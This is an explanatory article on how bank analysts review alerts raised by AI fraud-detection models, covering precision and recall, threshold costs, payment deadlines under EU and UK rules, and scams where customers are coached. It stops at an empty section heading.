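# Staff review of AI fraud alerts in banks: how it works and how reliable it is

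## What staff review of fraud alerts is

Staff review of fraud alerts is the process in which bank employees check payments, accounts or customers that a computer model or a fixed rule has marked as suspicious. A large bank handles too many payments for people to check each one, so a model scores them, often while the payment is still being processed, and employees review the small share that seems worth checking. Customers usually don't see the score or the review, only whether their payment goes through, is delayed or fails.

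In an invented example, a bank receives an instruction to send €4,800 from a customer's account to a payee the customer has never paid before. The bank's model compares the payment with the customer's earlier ones and gives it a score of 0.71 for how likely it is to be fraud. The score is above the bank's threshold of 0.60, so the payment becomes an alert. The payment system holds the money and puts the case in a queue. Minutes later, an analyst (an employee who reviews alerts) opens the case and sees that somebody registered a new phone to the account that morning. She calls the customer on a number the bank has had for years, and the customer knows nothing about the payment. The analyst records a verdict of fraud, and the bank refuses the payment.

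If the customer had said on the call that they had just bought a new phone and ordered a new kitchen, the analyst's verdict would have been "legitimate", and the kitchen firm would have received its deposit an hour late. If she had been unable to tell, she would have escalated the alert, which means passing it to a more senior analyst for a deeper check. A bank can also set a second, higher threshold above which its system refuses payments automatically. Analysts then see only the payments that score between the two thresholds, a range called the review band.

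### Counting the errors

A bank can make a mistake by letting a fraud through or by refusing an honest customer. Several measures describe how often each mistake happens, and they are easy to confuse, so this example uses simple, made-up numbers. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments in a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. The model raises alerts on 100 payments. Analysts review all 100, refuse 16 and release the rest.

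| What happens to the payment | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert, goes through | 5 | 9,895 | 9,900 |
| Alert, analyst releases it | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Alert, analyst refuses it | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| All payments | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases that are really fraud. It is 0.2% among all payments (20 in 10,000) but 15% among alerts (15 in 100), because the model flags payments that are more likely to be fraud before an analyst sees them. Anyone citing a base rate therefore has to specify which of the two they mean.

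Recall is the share of real frauds that the bank catches. If the bank refused every case that raised an alert, it would catch 15 of 20 frauds, a recall of 75%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the bank wrongly treats as fraud, here 85 of 9,980, or about 0.9%. Even with this low rate, precision, the share of cases treated as fraud that are fraud, would be only 15%. The bank would turn away between five and six honest customers for every fraud it stopped.

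After the analysts review the alerts, precision rises to 12 in 16, or 75%, and the false positive rate falls to 0.04%. Recall drops to 60%, because the analysts released three real frauds. Their review could not have raised recall at this threshold, because they see only alerts and five frauds never became alerts.

Analysts can help the bank catch more fraud because they let it use a lower threshold. Suppose the bank will accept no more than ten wrong refusals a day. Without analysts, it would have to raise the threshold until the model produced only ten false alarms, and it might then catch seven frauds instead of twelve. A fair comparison therefore has to let the bank without analysts use a threshold chosen for working without them.

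Yield is the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirm as fraud. It differs slightly from precision, the share of alerts that are actually fraud. In the example, yield is 16% and precision is 15%. The figures are close only because the three frauds the analysts missed nearly cancel out the four honest payments they refused. On the day of the review, the bank knows the yield but not how many of the 16 refused payments were fraudulent and how many were honest, which are the two middle columns of the table.

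Analysts can reach wrong verdicts because a case is hard or because of how they work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself. An analyst shows this bias by refusing the €4,800 payment because its score is high, without phoning to check, or by treating a payment as safe because no alert appeared. Researchers have studied the tendency in several professions. It matters in fraud review because a verdict that only repeats the score adds no information.

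### Fraud, scams and money laundering

The phone call settled the invented case because the fraud was unauthorised, meaning that someone other than the customer gave the instruction, for example by using stolen card details or taking over the account. The real customer can usually tell at once that they didn't give the instruction.

In a scam, the customer gives the payment instruction herself because a fraudster has tricked her, perhaps by posing as the bank, a tradesman or a new partner. In Britain this is usually called authorised push payment fraud. She uses her own phone, password and login, which removes many of the signs a model could detect. When the analyst rings to ask whether she made the payment, she truthfully says yes, and she may repeat a cover story the fraudster gave her for the call. The analyst then has to judge whether an honest customer is mistaken about who she is dealing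 with, and may have to talk her out of the payment. A review that works well against stolen cards could do poorly against scams, and an overall success rate would hide the difference.

Checks for money laundering are separate from checks for payment fraud, though a bank may run both on the same payment. Laundering means moving the proceeds of a crime to disguise where they came from, and the account that receives the money from a scam is often the first one used to launder it. In a laundering case the customer is a suspect, whereas in payment fraud she is normally the victim. A bank that suspects laundering reports it to a national authority, and the law commonly forbids it to tell the customer, so staff cannot phone her to discuss the suspicion openly. The bank may also never learn whether its suspicion was right. Much of the published research on alert review concerns money-laundering alerts,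 so applying its results to payment fraud requires care.

### What banks report

Between May and August 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them on credit scoring and fraud detection. Each workshop lasted three to four hours, and the ECB sent questions in advance. According to *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ECB slides that present the banks' answers anonymously, ten of the 13 used AI for fraud detection. Their models run in real time and produce alerts, which analysts follow up. The targets include fraudulent transactions, account takeover, identity fraud and loan fraud. Scams are not listed as a separate category.

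Most of the technology is well established. One example in the slides is gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the supervisors' article on the workshops, adds that banks use neural networks mainly for fraud detection. None of the banks used generative AI, the kind that writes text, to detect fraud, though this finding is probably the most likely to be out of date.

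None of the banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. The model that scored the €4,800 payment on Tuesday will score Wednesday's payments the same way, whatever the analyst decided. Her decision can change the model only if the bank's staff use it to make an adjustment. Some banks run such a feedback loop, which the ECB lists as an emerging practice.

The banks were content with the results. They told the supervisors of higher accuracy, lower fraud losses and fewer false positives, although Singh and colleagues note that the benefits remain difficult to quantify financially. These results are self-reported, and the ECB states that the slides are not a supervisory assessment. The article also warns against generalising from such a small sample to the whole sector. The supervisors picked the 13 banks from those that had already reported using AI for these purposes, so "ten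 of 13" is not an adoption rate.

According to the ECB, its ten banks made up about 26% of the large supervised banks that reported having AI fraud detection in production, which implies a total of about 38. The ECB's data collection for 2024 covered 110 banks. If both figures are for the same year, about a third of the large banks it supervises were using AI fraud detection.

Adoption is higher in a newer and broader survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). In it, 57% of responding firms were using AI for fraud detection at least in a pilot, including 29% that had fully deployed it and 28% that were testing or developing it. Of the more than two dozen uses in the survey, only fraud detection and software development had more firms in full deployment than at the pilot or development stage. These figures do not describe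 banks specifically, because the industry sample combines 203 fintechs (younger, technology-led financial firms) with 149 traditional institutions around the world.

Two larger published figures count any use of AI, including tools that help programmers write code. In a February 2026 speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Pedro Machado of the ECB's Supervisory Board said that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 86% of responding UK financial firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit the comparison between the two years.

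### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

Every bank in the ECB workshops kept some human involvement in fraud detection. This is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. Banks use the term for at least three arrangements, which protect the customer to very different degrees.

In the first, the model scores the payment and holds it until an analyst decides what to do, as in the case of the €4,800. In the second, the system approves or refuses the payment itself, and an analyst then confirms or reverses that decision. Reversing an approval does little good once the fraudster has emptied the account that received the money. In the third, a person reviews the decision only afterwards, and only if something prompts it. The ECB gives the example of a client complaint. When review depends on complaints, no one checks a wrongly refused payment if the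 customer just uses another card.

A chart in the annex counts the banks that chose each answer. For fraud detection, it appears to show five banks that manually review AI decisions, four that use AI to support decisions but not to make them, and none without a human in the loop. That adds up to nine banks, not ten, and the slides do not explain the difference.

The chart also has no separate category for review after the event, although the accompanying text says that some banks involve people in this way. Those banks may be among the five that reported manual review, or the missing tenth bank may be one of them. "Manual review of AI decisions" could describe an analyst who checks a blocked payment within minutes or one who opens the file three weeks later because the customer wrote in. The counts therefore support the claim that these banks involve people, but they do not establish how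 many have a person review the AI's score before the bank decides whether a payment goes through.

A lot can depend on that person, because banks' other controls are weaker than one might expect. Few of the banks in the workshops had automated tools to validate their models or explicit fallback procedures for when the AI fails; they relied on their ordinary framework for managing model risk. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire in the British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Firms seem aware that human oversight could weaken. Among respondents to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of those from industry named its loss as a leading risk of AI, compared with 42% of regulators.

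Supervisors' descriptions of staff review are somewhat at odds. Singh and colleagues write that banks reported human oversight of real-time fraud alerts, so that somebody can step in when necessary, but they also count it among the benefits of AI that it "minimises the need for manual reviews". Both can be true if the remaining reviews are the ones where a person makes a difference. Neither the article nor the slides report how often analysts overrule the model, or how often they are right when they do. Without such figures, a bank can show that its staff look at alerts, but not how many more frauds would succeed, or how many more honest customers it would turn away, if they stopped.

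## How a payment becomes an alert

Before an analyst opens a case, the bank's software has gathered data about the payment, turned it into numbers, computed a score and compared the score with a threshold. How long the bank can then hold the payment depends on how the customer is paying. In the invented €4,800 case, the analyst had time to phone because the money was going out as an ordinary transfer rather than an instant payment, which would have given the bank ten seconds.

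### Data and features

A payment instruction contains little more than an amount, a currency, a time and the payee's account number, so the bank adds data from other sources. The agreed text of the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, issued in April (Council of the EU, 2026), lists the data that a payer's bank may use to monitor payments. The list is a fair guide to what fraud models use, and it covers the customer's usual behaviour, the account's history, the device and internet address behind the payment, information about the payee, and data shared by other banks.

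The software uses these data to compute features, the numbers that the model takes as its input. Some features describe the speed of spending, such as how many payments left the account in the past hour. Others describe the device, such as how many hours ago the bank first saw the phone. Others describe the payee, such as whether the customer has paid them before and how many other people have paid them this week. An account that receives first payments from nine strangers in a day may be collecting money from scams, or it may belong to somebody selling concert tickets.

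Under the agreed text, the payee's bank must monitor incoming payments too. The data it may use includes the history of the receiving account, which might show that the account was empty until last week, but nothing about the payer's device or login. The text would also require banks to exchange data when they have good reason to suspect a customer of fraud, which would let them combine some of this information.

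Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, used 6.4 million simulated mobile-money payments to test how much the links between accounts help detect fraud. Adding features such as the number of different senders who had paid the recipient did not improve the model's overall ranking of payments. But in a separate experiment with a ring of cooperating accounts, a model with these features caught every fraudulent payment, while one without them missed about a quarter. Sharma computed the features from the whole set of payments, including those made after the one being scored, so a bank scoring payments live would probably gain less.

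### Rules and models

Banks commonly run a set of rules alongside a model. A rule is a fixed condition written by staff. For example, a rule might hold any payment above €3,000 to a new payee if the customer registered a new phone in the past 24 hours. Staff can write a rule the same day they learn of a new trick, and anyone can see why it produced an alert. But fraudsters can also work out the rule and stay just under the limit, for example by sending €2,990. Rules suit information that needs little judgment, such as a list of stolen login details, which the agreed EU text would require banks to take into account.

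A model learns from past payments whose outcome the bank believes it knows. Banks that took part in the ECB's workshops had often started using AI in one channel, region or step of the process, and most had built their models in-house.

The usual model is a set of boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer registered this phone in the past day or has paid this payee before. The answers lead to a number that raises or lowers the odds of fraud (the chance that the payment is fraud divided by the chance that it isn't). Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and a model may contain hundreds of trees.

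Suppose the training data contain one fraud for every 20 legitimate payments, so the model starts from odds of 0.05. For the €4,800 payment, the trees multiply the odds by 8 for the new phone, by 4 for the new payee and by 1.5 for the large amount. This gives odds of 0.05 × 8 × 4 × 1.5 = 2.4, which convert to a score of 2.4 / 3.4, or 0.71. The effects are rarely this separate in a real model. One tree can test both the phone and the payee, so a new phone can raise the odds by more when the payee is also new.

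Some banks use neural networks, which pass the data through layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights. These networks can take in a customer's sequence of payments directly, so staff have less need to design features, but their scores are harder to explain. Sharma added a small autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce legitimate payments and reproduces unusual ones badly. Its signal did not improve the overall ranking, though it helped among payments with middling scores. Unusual payments are often honest, such as when a customer buys a new kitchen. Under the agreed EU text, an unusual payment does not by itself justify a suspicion of fraud.

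Sharma's study also gives a reason to distrust near-perfect results on simulated data. An early version of the model scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked frauds above legitimate payments. Sharma traced this to a quirk of the simulator. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount almost exactly in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments. Real frauds are unlikely to show such a clear pattern, and Sharma removed the sender's balances from the data.

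### What a score of 0.71 means

A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of fraud, so that about 71% of payments scoring 0.71 turn out to be fraudulent. The score in the example is far from calibrated. Suppose one in 2,000 of the bank's payments is fraudulent. To train the model, staff kept every fraudulent payment but only one in a hundred legitimate ones, a common way to handle rare fraud. This made the odds of fraud in the training data a hundred times higher than among the bank's actual payments. The score of 0.71 is equivalent to odds of about 2.4, and dividing by 100 to correct for the sampling gives 0.024, a probability of about 2.3%.

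Often the distortion in the scores has no simple cause. In those cases, staff take payments that the model did not see in training, compare their scores with whether they were fraudulent, and fit a curve that converts each score into an observed fraud rate. They have to repeat this when the fraud rate changes.

A bank needs calibration to weigh the chance of fraud against an amount of money, but not to pick out its 1,000 most suspicious payments, because calibration normally leaves the ranking unchanged. Calibration also matters for the analyst, who may see an uncalibrated score of 0.71 and think the payment is probably fraud, although about 98 in 100 payments with that score are legitimate.

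### Where to put the threshold

A bank that has to choose between blocking a payment and letting it through can compare the expected costs. Let *p* be the calibrated probability of fraud, *F* the cost of a false block and *M* the cost of a missed fraud. Blocking costs *F* if the payment is honest, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Letting the payment through costs *p* × *M* on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

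*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false block costs the bank €40 in staff time and lost goodwill, and a missed fraud costs it the full payment. The threshold for blocking is then a fraud probability of 40 / 4,840, or 0.8%, for a €4,800 payment and 40 / 100, or 40%, for a €60 purchase. A single threshold would be wrong for most payments. The €4,800 payment has a 2.3% probability of fraud, well above 0.8%, so a bank without analysts would save money by blocking it, even though it is almost certainly legitimate.

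A missed fraud costs the bank little if the customer bears the loss, so *M* is small and the bank has little reason to intervene. Lawmakers have been shifting more of the loss to banks. In Britain, a requirement to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud took effect on 7 October 2024 (FCA, 2024). Under the agreed EU text, a bank that has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud but does not suspend the payment would bear the loss, unless the customer was the fraudster. The bank would also carry the burden of proof. Both changes raise *M*, which lowers the threshold and should produce more alerts.

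The law also limits how far a bank can follow the formula. Blocking a €4,800 payment is profitable at a 1% chance of fraud, but a bank that blocked every such payment would probably struggle to show objectively justified reasons for suspicion.

Instead of releasing or blocking a payment, the bank can have an analyst review it. Suppose a review costs €4, counting five minutes of work and the inconvenience of the delay. If analysts never made mistakes, reviewing a €4,800 payment would be cheaper than releasing or blocking it whenever the probability of fraud was between 0.08% and 90%. The bank would therefore review nearly every large payment with any sign of fraud.

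Real analysts do make mistakes. If they catch a share *s* of the frauds they review and wrongly refuse a share *f* of the honest payments, the expected cost of a review is:

€4 + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

In the earlier invented example, analysts caught 12 of the 15 frauds among their alerts and refused about 5% of the honest payments. With those figures, the review band for a €4,800 payment runs from a 0.16% chance of fraud to only 3.4%. At a 10% chance, blocking the payment costs €36 on average, while review costs about €102, including €96 from frauds that analysts release by mistake. An analyst should still review the payment at 2.3%, but the bank should automatically block one at 10%.

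The result is sensitive to the assumed €40 cost of a false block. If a false block cost €400, perhaps because the customer was paying the deposit on a house, the upper edge of the band would rise to 28%. Still, a bank needs to know how often its analysts are right to work out which payments to send them. Online retailers that send orders with middling scores to staff face the same problem.

### When analysts run out of time

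The cost formula does not include the number of alerts it produces. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a day, of which 500 are fraudulent, and its model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of only 0.2%. The model raises alerts on 400 frauds and on 0.2% of the 999,500 legitimate payments, which is 1,999. Its precision is 400 out of 2,399, or about 17%. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 200 hours to review, which would occupy about 29 analysts for seven hours each.

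A small change in the false positive rate greatly changes the number of false alerts, because the rate applies to almost a million honest payments. Recall stays at 80% throughout the table.

| False positive rate | False alerts | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 29% | 117 |
| 0.2% | 1,999 | 17% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 4,998 | 7% | 450 |

The share of payments that are fraudulent matters just as much. In the simulated data that Sharma used, 0.129% of all payments were fraudulent, and at that rate the same model would have a precision of 34%. Among transfers alone, 0.77% were fraudulent, which would raise the precision to 76%. These simulated rates may not resemble any bank's, but they show why a bank can learn little about a model's precision on one type of payment from its precision on another.

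If the bank has 20 analysts instead of 29, they can review only 1,680 alerts a day, and the bank has to drop the other 719. It does this by raising its threshold, even if the cost formula gives a lower one, and some of the dropped alerts will be frauds. Under the formula, a payment of €4,800, as in the example, would go to an analyst if its probability of fraud were at least 0.16%. The bank's actual threshold, a score of 0.60, corresponds to a probability of about 1.5%, almost ten times as high. A shortage of analysts could explain the gap.

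A bank short of time can do better by ranking alerts by expected loss instead of by probability. A 5% chance of losing €4,800 is an expected loss of €240, while a 60% chance of losing €90 is an expected loss of €54. Ranking by expected loss alone would leave people who lose small sums unprotected, so the bank needs another way to handle those payments. It can refuse the €90 payment automatically, because 60% is well above the cost threshold of 31% for that amount.

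The bank could also keep its threshold and let the queue grow. That works only if the payments can wait.

### How long a payment can wait

Card payments must be approved or declined too quickly for a person to review them first. Visa's *Transaction monitoring* describes how card issuers and their processors handle transactions that move money from a card into another account or a digital wallet. Their systems assess each transaction within milliseconds and automatically block suspicious ones. An ordinary purchase also needs an answer while the customer is at the till. The bank can decline it and message her to ask whether she made it, after which she can try again. An analyst who opens the alert later can still block the card before the next purchase.

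Under existing EU law, money sent by instant euro transfer must be available in the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. A five-minute review takes thirty times as long. Ordinary euro transfers can take until the end of the next business day, which gives an analyst time to look at the account and ring the customer.

The planned Payment Services Regulation keeps both limits but changes what banks must do within them. If the payer's bank has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, it must suspend an ordinary transfer, tell the customer what information it needs, and make all reasonable efforts to reach her. If staff can't reach her by the end of the next business day, the bank must decide with the information it has. For instant transfers, the bank doesn't have to consult the customer. It decides using its monitoring and any other information it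 has, and must report a refusal within the same ten seconds. According to an explanatory passage in the text, a bank that refuses or suspends a payment solely by automated means must have suitable safeguards for the customer's rights.

The payee's bank provides a second check. It may return money if it has good reason to think the payment is fraudulent, and it must do so when the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". For an instant transfer, the ten-second limit covers both banks' checks.

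None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still had to vote at second reading, although the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. According to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If publication came in January 2027, banks would have to comply from late 2028.

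FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) describes a rule change that lets British banks hold a suspicious payment for up to three days beyond the usual limit, which is the end of the day after the order. The FCA puts the total at four business days, so a payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday. The rule covers payments that customers send from their accounts, and the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

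The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It may then delay the payment only for as long as it needs to question the customer or another relevant party. If nobody has opened the alert by the deadline, the bank probably can't delay the payment any further, unless the model's output alone amounts to reasonable grounds. The extra days are probably most useful against scams, because one phone call may not convince a customer that, for example, her new partner doesn't exist.

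| Payment | Time available | Who can decide in time |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Moments | Rules and model |
| Instant euro transfer | Ten seconds | Rules and model |
| Ordinary euro transfer | Until the end of the next business day | Analyst |
| UK transfer, with grounds for suspicion | Up to four business days | Analyst |

Analysts review card purchases and instant transfers after the system has already decided, so they can only try to correct its mistakes. If the system has refused an honest customer's payment, the analyst can clear the customer to pay again. If it has let a fraudulent instant transfer through, the money is already in the payee's account, and the analyst can only ask the other bank to freeze whatever is left. A fraudulent card purchase is often easier to undo, because the merchant normally receives the money later and the card issuer may be able to reclaim it through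 a chargeback. With ordinary transfers, analysts can prevent both kinds of mistake if they review the alert before the deadline.

A bank can gain time by raising alerts on accounts as well as payments. In the €4,800 case, somebody had registered a new phone that morning. If the bank had raised an alert then, an analyst could have called the customer before anyone tried to move the money, and it would not have mattered whether the transfer was instant.

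## What analysts do with an alert

The alert for the €4,800 payment joins a queue with the day's other alerts. An analyst opens it, looks through the account, may contact the customer, decides what should happen to the money and writes down her reasons. How much her review improves on the model's score depends mainly on whether she learns anything the model did not take into account.

### The queue

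Some alerts never reach an analyst. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the bank's system first sends the alert to the customer. If the customer doesn't respond, the alert goes to a specialist. When the specialists run out of time, the bank drops the remaining alerts or sometimes puts them in a backlog. Contacting the customer needs no staff, since the bank can use text messages or phone notifications, as *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021) points out.

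Analysts who take alerts in order of arrival may work on a payment that could wait until tomorrow while the deadline for another passes. A bank therefore has reason to sort the queue by deadline as well as by score and amount.

Deadlines are especially tight on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated this system with a small team of analysts. If the analysts did not decide on a payment in time, the alert expired and the payment went through, just as if the team had judged it legitimate. Under one fixed alert rule, 52% of alerts expired when the analysts' hours were spread evenly across the day. Moving the same hours to the busy times cut this to 2%.

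The simulation also compared fixed alert thresholds with one that rises as the queue grows. The fixed thresholds did better with six analysts but not with three.

### How long a review takes

Little public data exists on how long analysts spend on each alert, so researchers tend to guess. Zeimarani and colleagues assume a median of six minutes and say they have no public source for it. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes for a money-laundering alert and labels the figure hypothetical. In one of its scenarios, a model raises about 255 alerts a day, which would take 12 to 14 analysts to review. At six minutes per alert, four or five analysts could review them all. The five minutes used in the earlier cost example is also a guess.

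Review times probably also vary widely between alerts. The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a British regulator's review of 60 confirmed cases at six firms, mentions a firm that made 11 calls to one victim over six weeks. A bank that staffs its team for the typical alert would not have time for such a case.

Some teams appear to be too small. The FCA's *Anti-fraud controls and complaint handling in firms* (2023), which covered 12 firms, found that fraud and complaints teams did not always have enough resources, and that customers could wait a long time on the phone to report a fraud. Better figures may be hard to get. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), had no comparable data from firms on how often they hold payments or how many honest payments they delay.

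### Old evidence and new evidence

An alert shows the analyst much of the information the bank already has. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists the contents of a money-laundering alert: the rule or score that triggered it, the surrounding transactions, and the customer's profile with notes and earlier alerts. For payment fraud, device and login history also matters.

In the €4,800 case, the analyst sees a new phone, a new payee and an unusually large amount. The model already used these facts to compute the score, so they don't make the payment riskier than the score suggests. After correction for the way the bank trained the model, the payment had about a 2.3% chance of being fraud, which already includes an eightfold increase in the odds for the new phone. If she counts the phone again, she multiplies the odds by 8 a second time and overestimates the chance of fraud at 16%.

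An analyst can catch a mistake by rereading the model's inputs. For example, a phone recorded as new may be the customer's old one after a reset. But most of what an analyst can add has to come from information outside those inputs.

| Step | Does it bring in new evidence? |
|---|---|
| Reading the score and the rules that triggered the alert | No |
| Reading the payment and device history | Rarely, unless the data contain an error |
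| Tracing linked accounts | Only if the model does not already use the links |
| Reading notes of earlier calls | Often, because many models use only numbers |
| Calling the customer | Yes, though she may be mistaken or coached |
| Asking for an invoice or contract | Yes, though it may be forged |
| Asking the payee's bank about the account | Yes |

What analysts do with an alert differs between banks because their models use different data. According to *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2024), the AI used in money laundering cases mostly analyses only some of the sources, such as transactions. Staff go through the rest by hand, including legal documents, sanctions lists and social media.

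An analyst who doesn't know what went into a score can't tell whether her review adds any new information. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) quotes an analyst at a European bank who thought manual review gave a broader picture, including where customers live and which stores they visit. The analyst believed the model "probably" used only transactions, but wasn't sure.

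A phone call to the customer gives the analyst new evidence, but how much depends on the kind of fraud. In an invented example, 10,000 payments each have a 2.3% chance of being fraud, and half of the 230 expected frauds are unauthorised and half are scams. An analyst asks every customer whether they made the payment. A few honest customers have forgotten about it, and a few fraudsters have taken over the customer's phone number and answer the call themselves.

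| Answer | Unauthorised fraud | Scam | Honest payment | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, that wasn't me" | 110 | 0 | 10 | 92% |
| "Yes, I made it" | 5 | 115 | 9,760 | 1.2% |

If the customer says she didn't make the payment, it is almost certainly fraud. If she says she did, the chance of fraud falls only to 1.2%, still above the 0.8% at which blocking a €4,800 payment became cheaper than letting it through. Almost all the remaining frauds are scams, so the analyst needs to ask something else, such as how she found the payee or whether anyone told her what to say to the bank.

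### What each decision does to the customer

If the analyst releases a legitimate payment, the customer has lost only time. In the PSR's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of UK adults said they were happy to accept slight delays in return for security. They might be less willing to accept a delay of several days. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that delays to business payments can disrupt payroll, supply chains and property deals.

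A fraudulent payment is hard to recover once it is released. Banks that had sent scam payments told Frontier Economics that the receiving banks returned 16% of the value of claims. In Brazil, the central bank's recovery mechanism returned 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. British customers usually have a right to a refund of up to £85,000 from their bank. They can lose that right if they ignore warnings, but the PSR (2026) reports that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care.

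Refusing a payment protects the money temporarily. A customer making a legitimate payment has to try again or pay another way. A scam victim may do the same, and the FCA found that some victims sent money from accounts at other firms or opened new accounts.

Freezing the account goes further, because it stops the customer from paying for rent and groceries as well as blocking the suspicious payment. A consumer organisation told Frontier Economics about a victim who could barely leave home and relied on online banking. Banks can also use milder restrictions. In the romance cases, some firms set daily transfer limits, stopped customers from adding new payees, or blocked online banking so that customers had to phone to make a payment. One firm closed a victim's account after everything else had failed.

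Escalation makes the customer wait longer. British banks can also call the police under the Banking Protocol, although firms told the FCA that even a police visit doesn't always convince victims that they are being scammed.

The analyst has to record her decision, whatever it is. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on using a language model to investigate card fraud, describes the need to record both the evidence and the reasoning that leads from it to the verdict. A later reader learns little from a note that says only "Customer confirmed payment." If the note adds that the customer sent the invoice and that the account number matches the one on last year's invoice, the reader can see that the verdict rests on something other than the score.

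An analyst's record of a case can also help other customers. Several firms in the FCA's romance fraud review added confirmed fraudsters' account details to internal blocklists. But some analysts recorded only bank transfers and left out cash withdrawals, card payments and gift cards, so the files understated the victims' losses.

### Coached customers

Some scammers prepare their victims for a call from the bank. ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026), a warning from an Australian bank, describes customers who repeat scripted answers, such as that they have done their own research and nobody is helping them invest. Some walk into a branch wearing headphones through which the scammer tells them what to say. ANZ doesn't say how often this happens.

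The FCA found that victims gave misleading explanations in 42% of the 60 romance fraud cases it reviewed, and one victim produced fabricated documents. However, it reviewed only cases in which the victim had lost money. Staff probably find it easier to stop customers who tell the truth, so the share may be lower among all attempted romance frauds.

Staff also missed scams when the customer was fairly open. One victim wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because a "partner" in the military supposedly accepted nothing else. Staff approved the payment despite signs that included screenshots of their conversations, and failed to recognise the fraud in four separate interventions. Another victim sent £190,000 abroad in 15 payments through a branch, saying it was for property. Staff did not ask for documents or question why the money was going to accounts in several different names. PYMNTS's *Authorized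 Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that employees of PNC, an American bank, missed warning signs in a $390,000 scam during two transactions on consecutive days.

If an analyst releases a fraudulent first payment, later ones can be harder to catch, because a bank's system is less likely to raise an alert once it treats the payee as trusted. Romance fraudsters often start by asking for small sums. Their victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening, according to the trade association UK Finance, so an analyst who releases the first may never see the rest.

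In the more successful conversations in the FCA's review, staff gave customers evidence as well as asking for it. One sent a customer case studies of romance scams and called back later, by which time the customer had become suspicious too. Others helped customers run a reverse image search, which can show that a partner's photo belongs to someone else. A firm that relied heavily on standard chat scripts had poor outcomes in nearly all the cases the FCA reviewed.

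Telling customers that a payment might be a scam may not be enough. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* reports an Australian survey from January 2026 in which 30% of scam victims said they had suspected a scam and gone ahead anyway.

### How well calls and warnings work

We can't tell from the FCA's cases how often calls succeed, because the review left out the frauds that firms prevented. In their simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts refuse 55% of the social-engineering scams they review and 85% of the account takeovers. It seems plausible that scams are harder for analysts, but these rates weren't measured.

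Wider statistics are encouraging, but they reflect the combined effect of many anti-fraud measures. Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of scams sent over Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the year after mandatory refunds began in October 2024 than in 2023. Banks had improved their models, warnings, payment holds and staff training over the same period, so the fall can't be credited to any one of them. UK Finance objects that the estimate undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often report late. Frontier Economics also says it can't yet assess the effect on long-running scams.

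Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, found that banks outside the four largest detected and stopped 19% of scam transactions by value in the 2022–23 financial year, though the share varied widely between banks. Most of these banks had introduced or were planning ways to stop or hold payments. Losses fell from 77% of the value of scam transactions in the first half of the year to 62% in the second, and ASIC thought the work on holds had helped, according to FST's *'Nascent & immature'*. These figures also lack a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

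How well automated warnings work may depend on when they appear and which payments trigger them. The PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests showing them mainly on high-risk payments, and considers whether they would work better while the customer is still shopping than when she is about to pay. These suggestions draw on general behavioural research. A bank could test them more directly by randomly assigning similar alerts to different warnings or kinds of call and comparing the losses, but no bank seems to have published such a test. Some British firms told Frontier Economics that they test different warnings by scam type and payment size, so banks may have better evidence internally.

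### Closing alerts or ordering them

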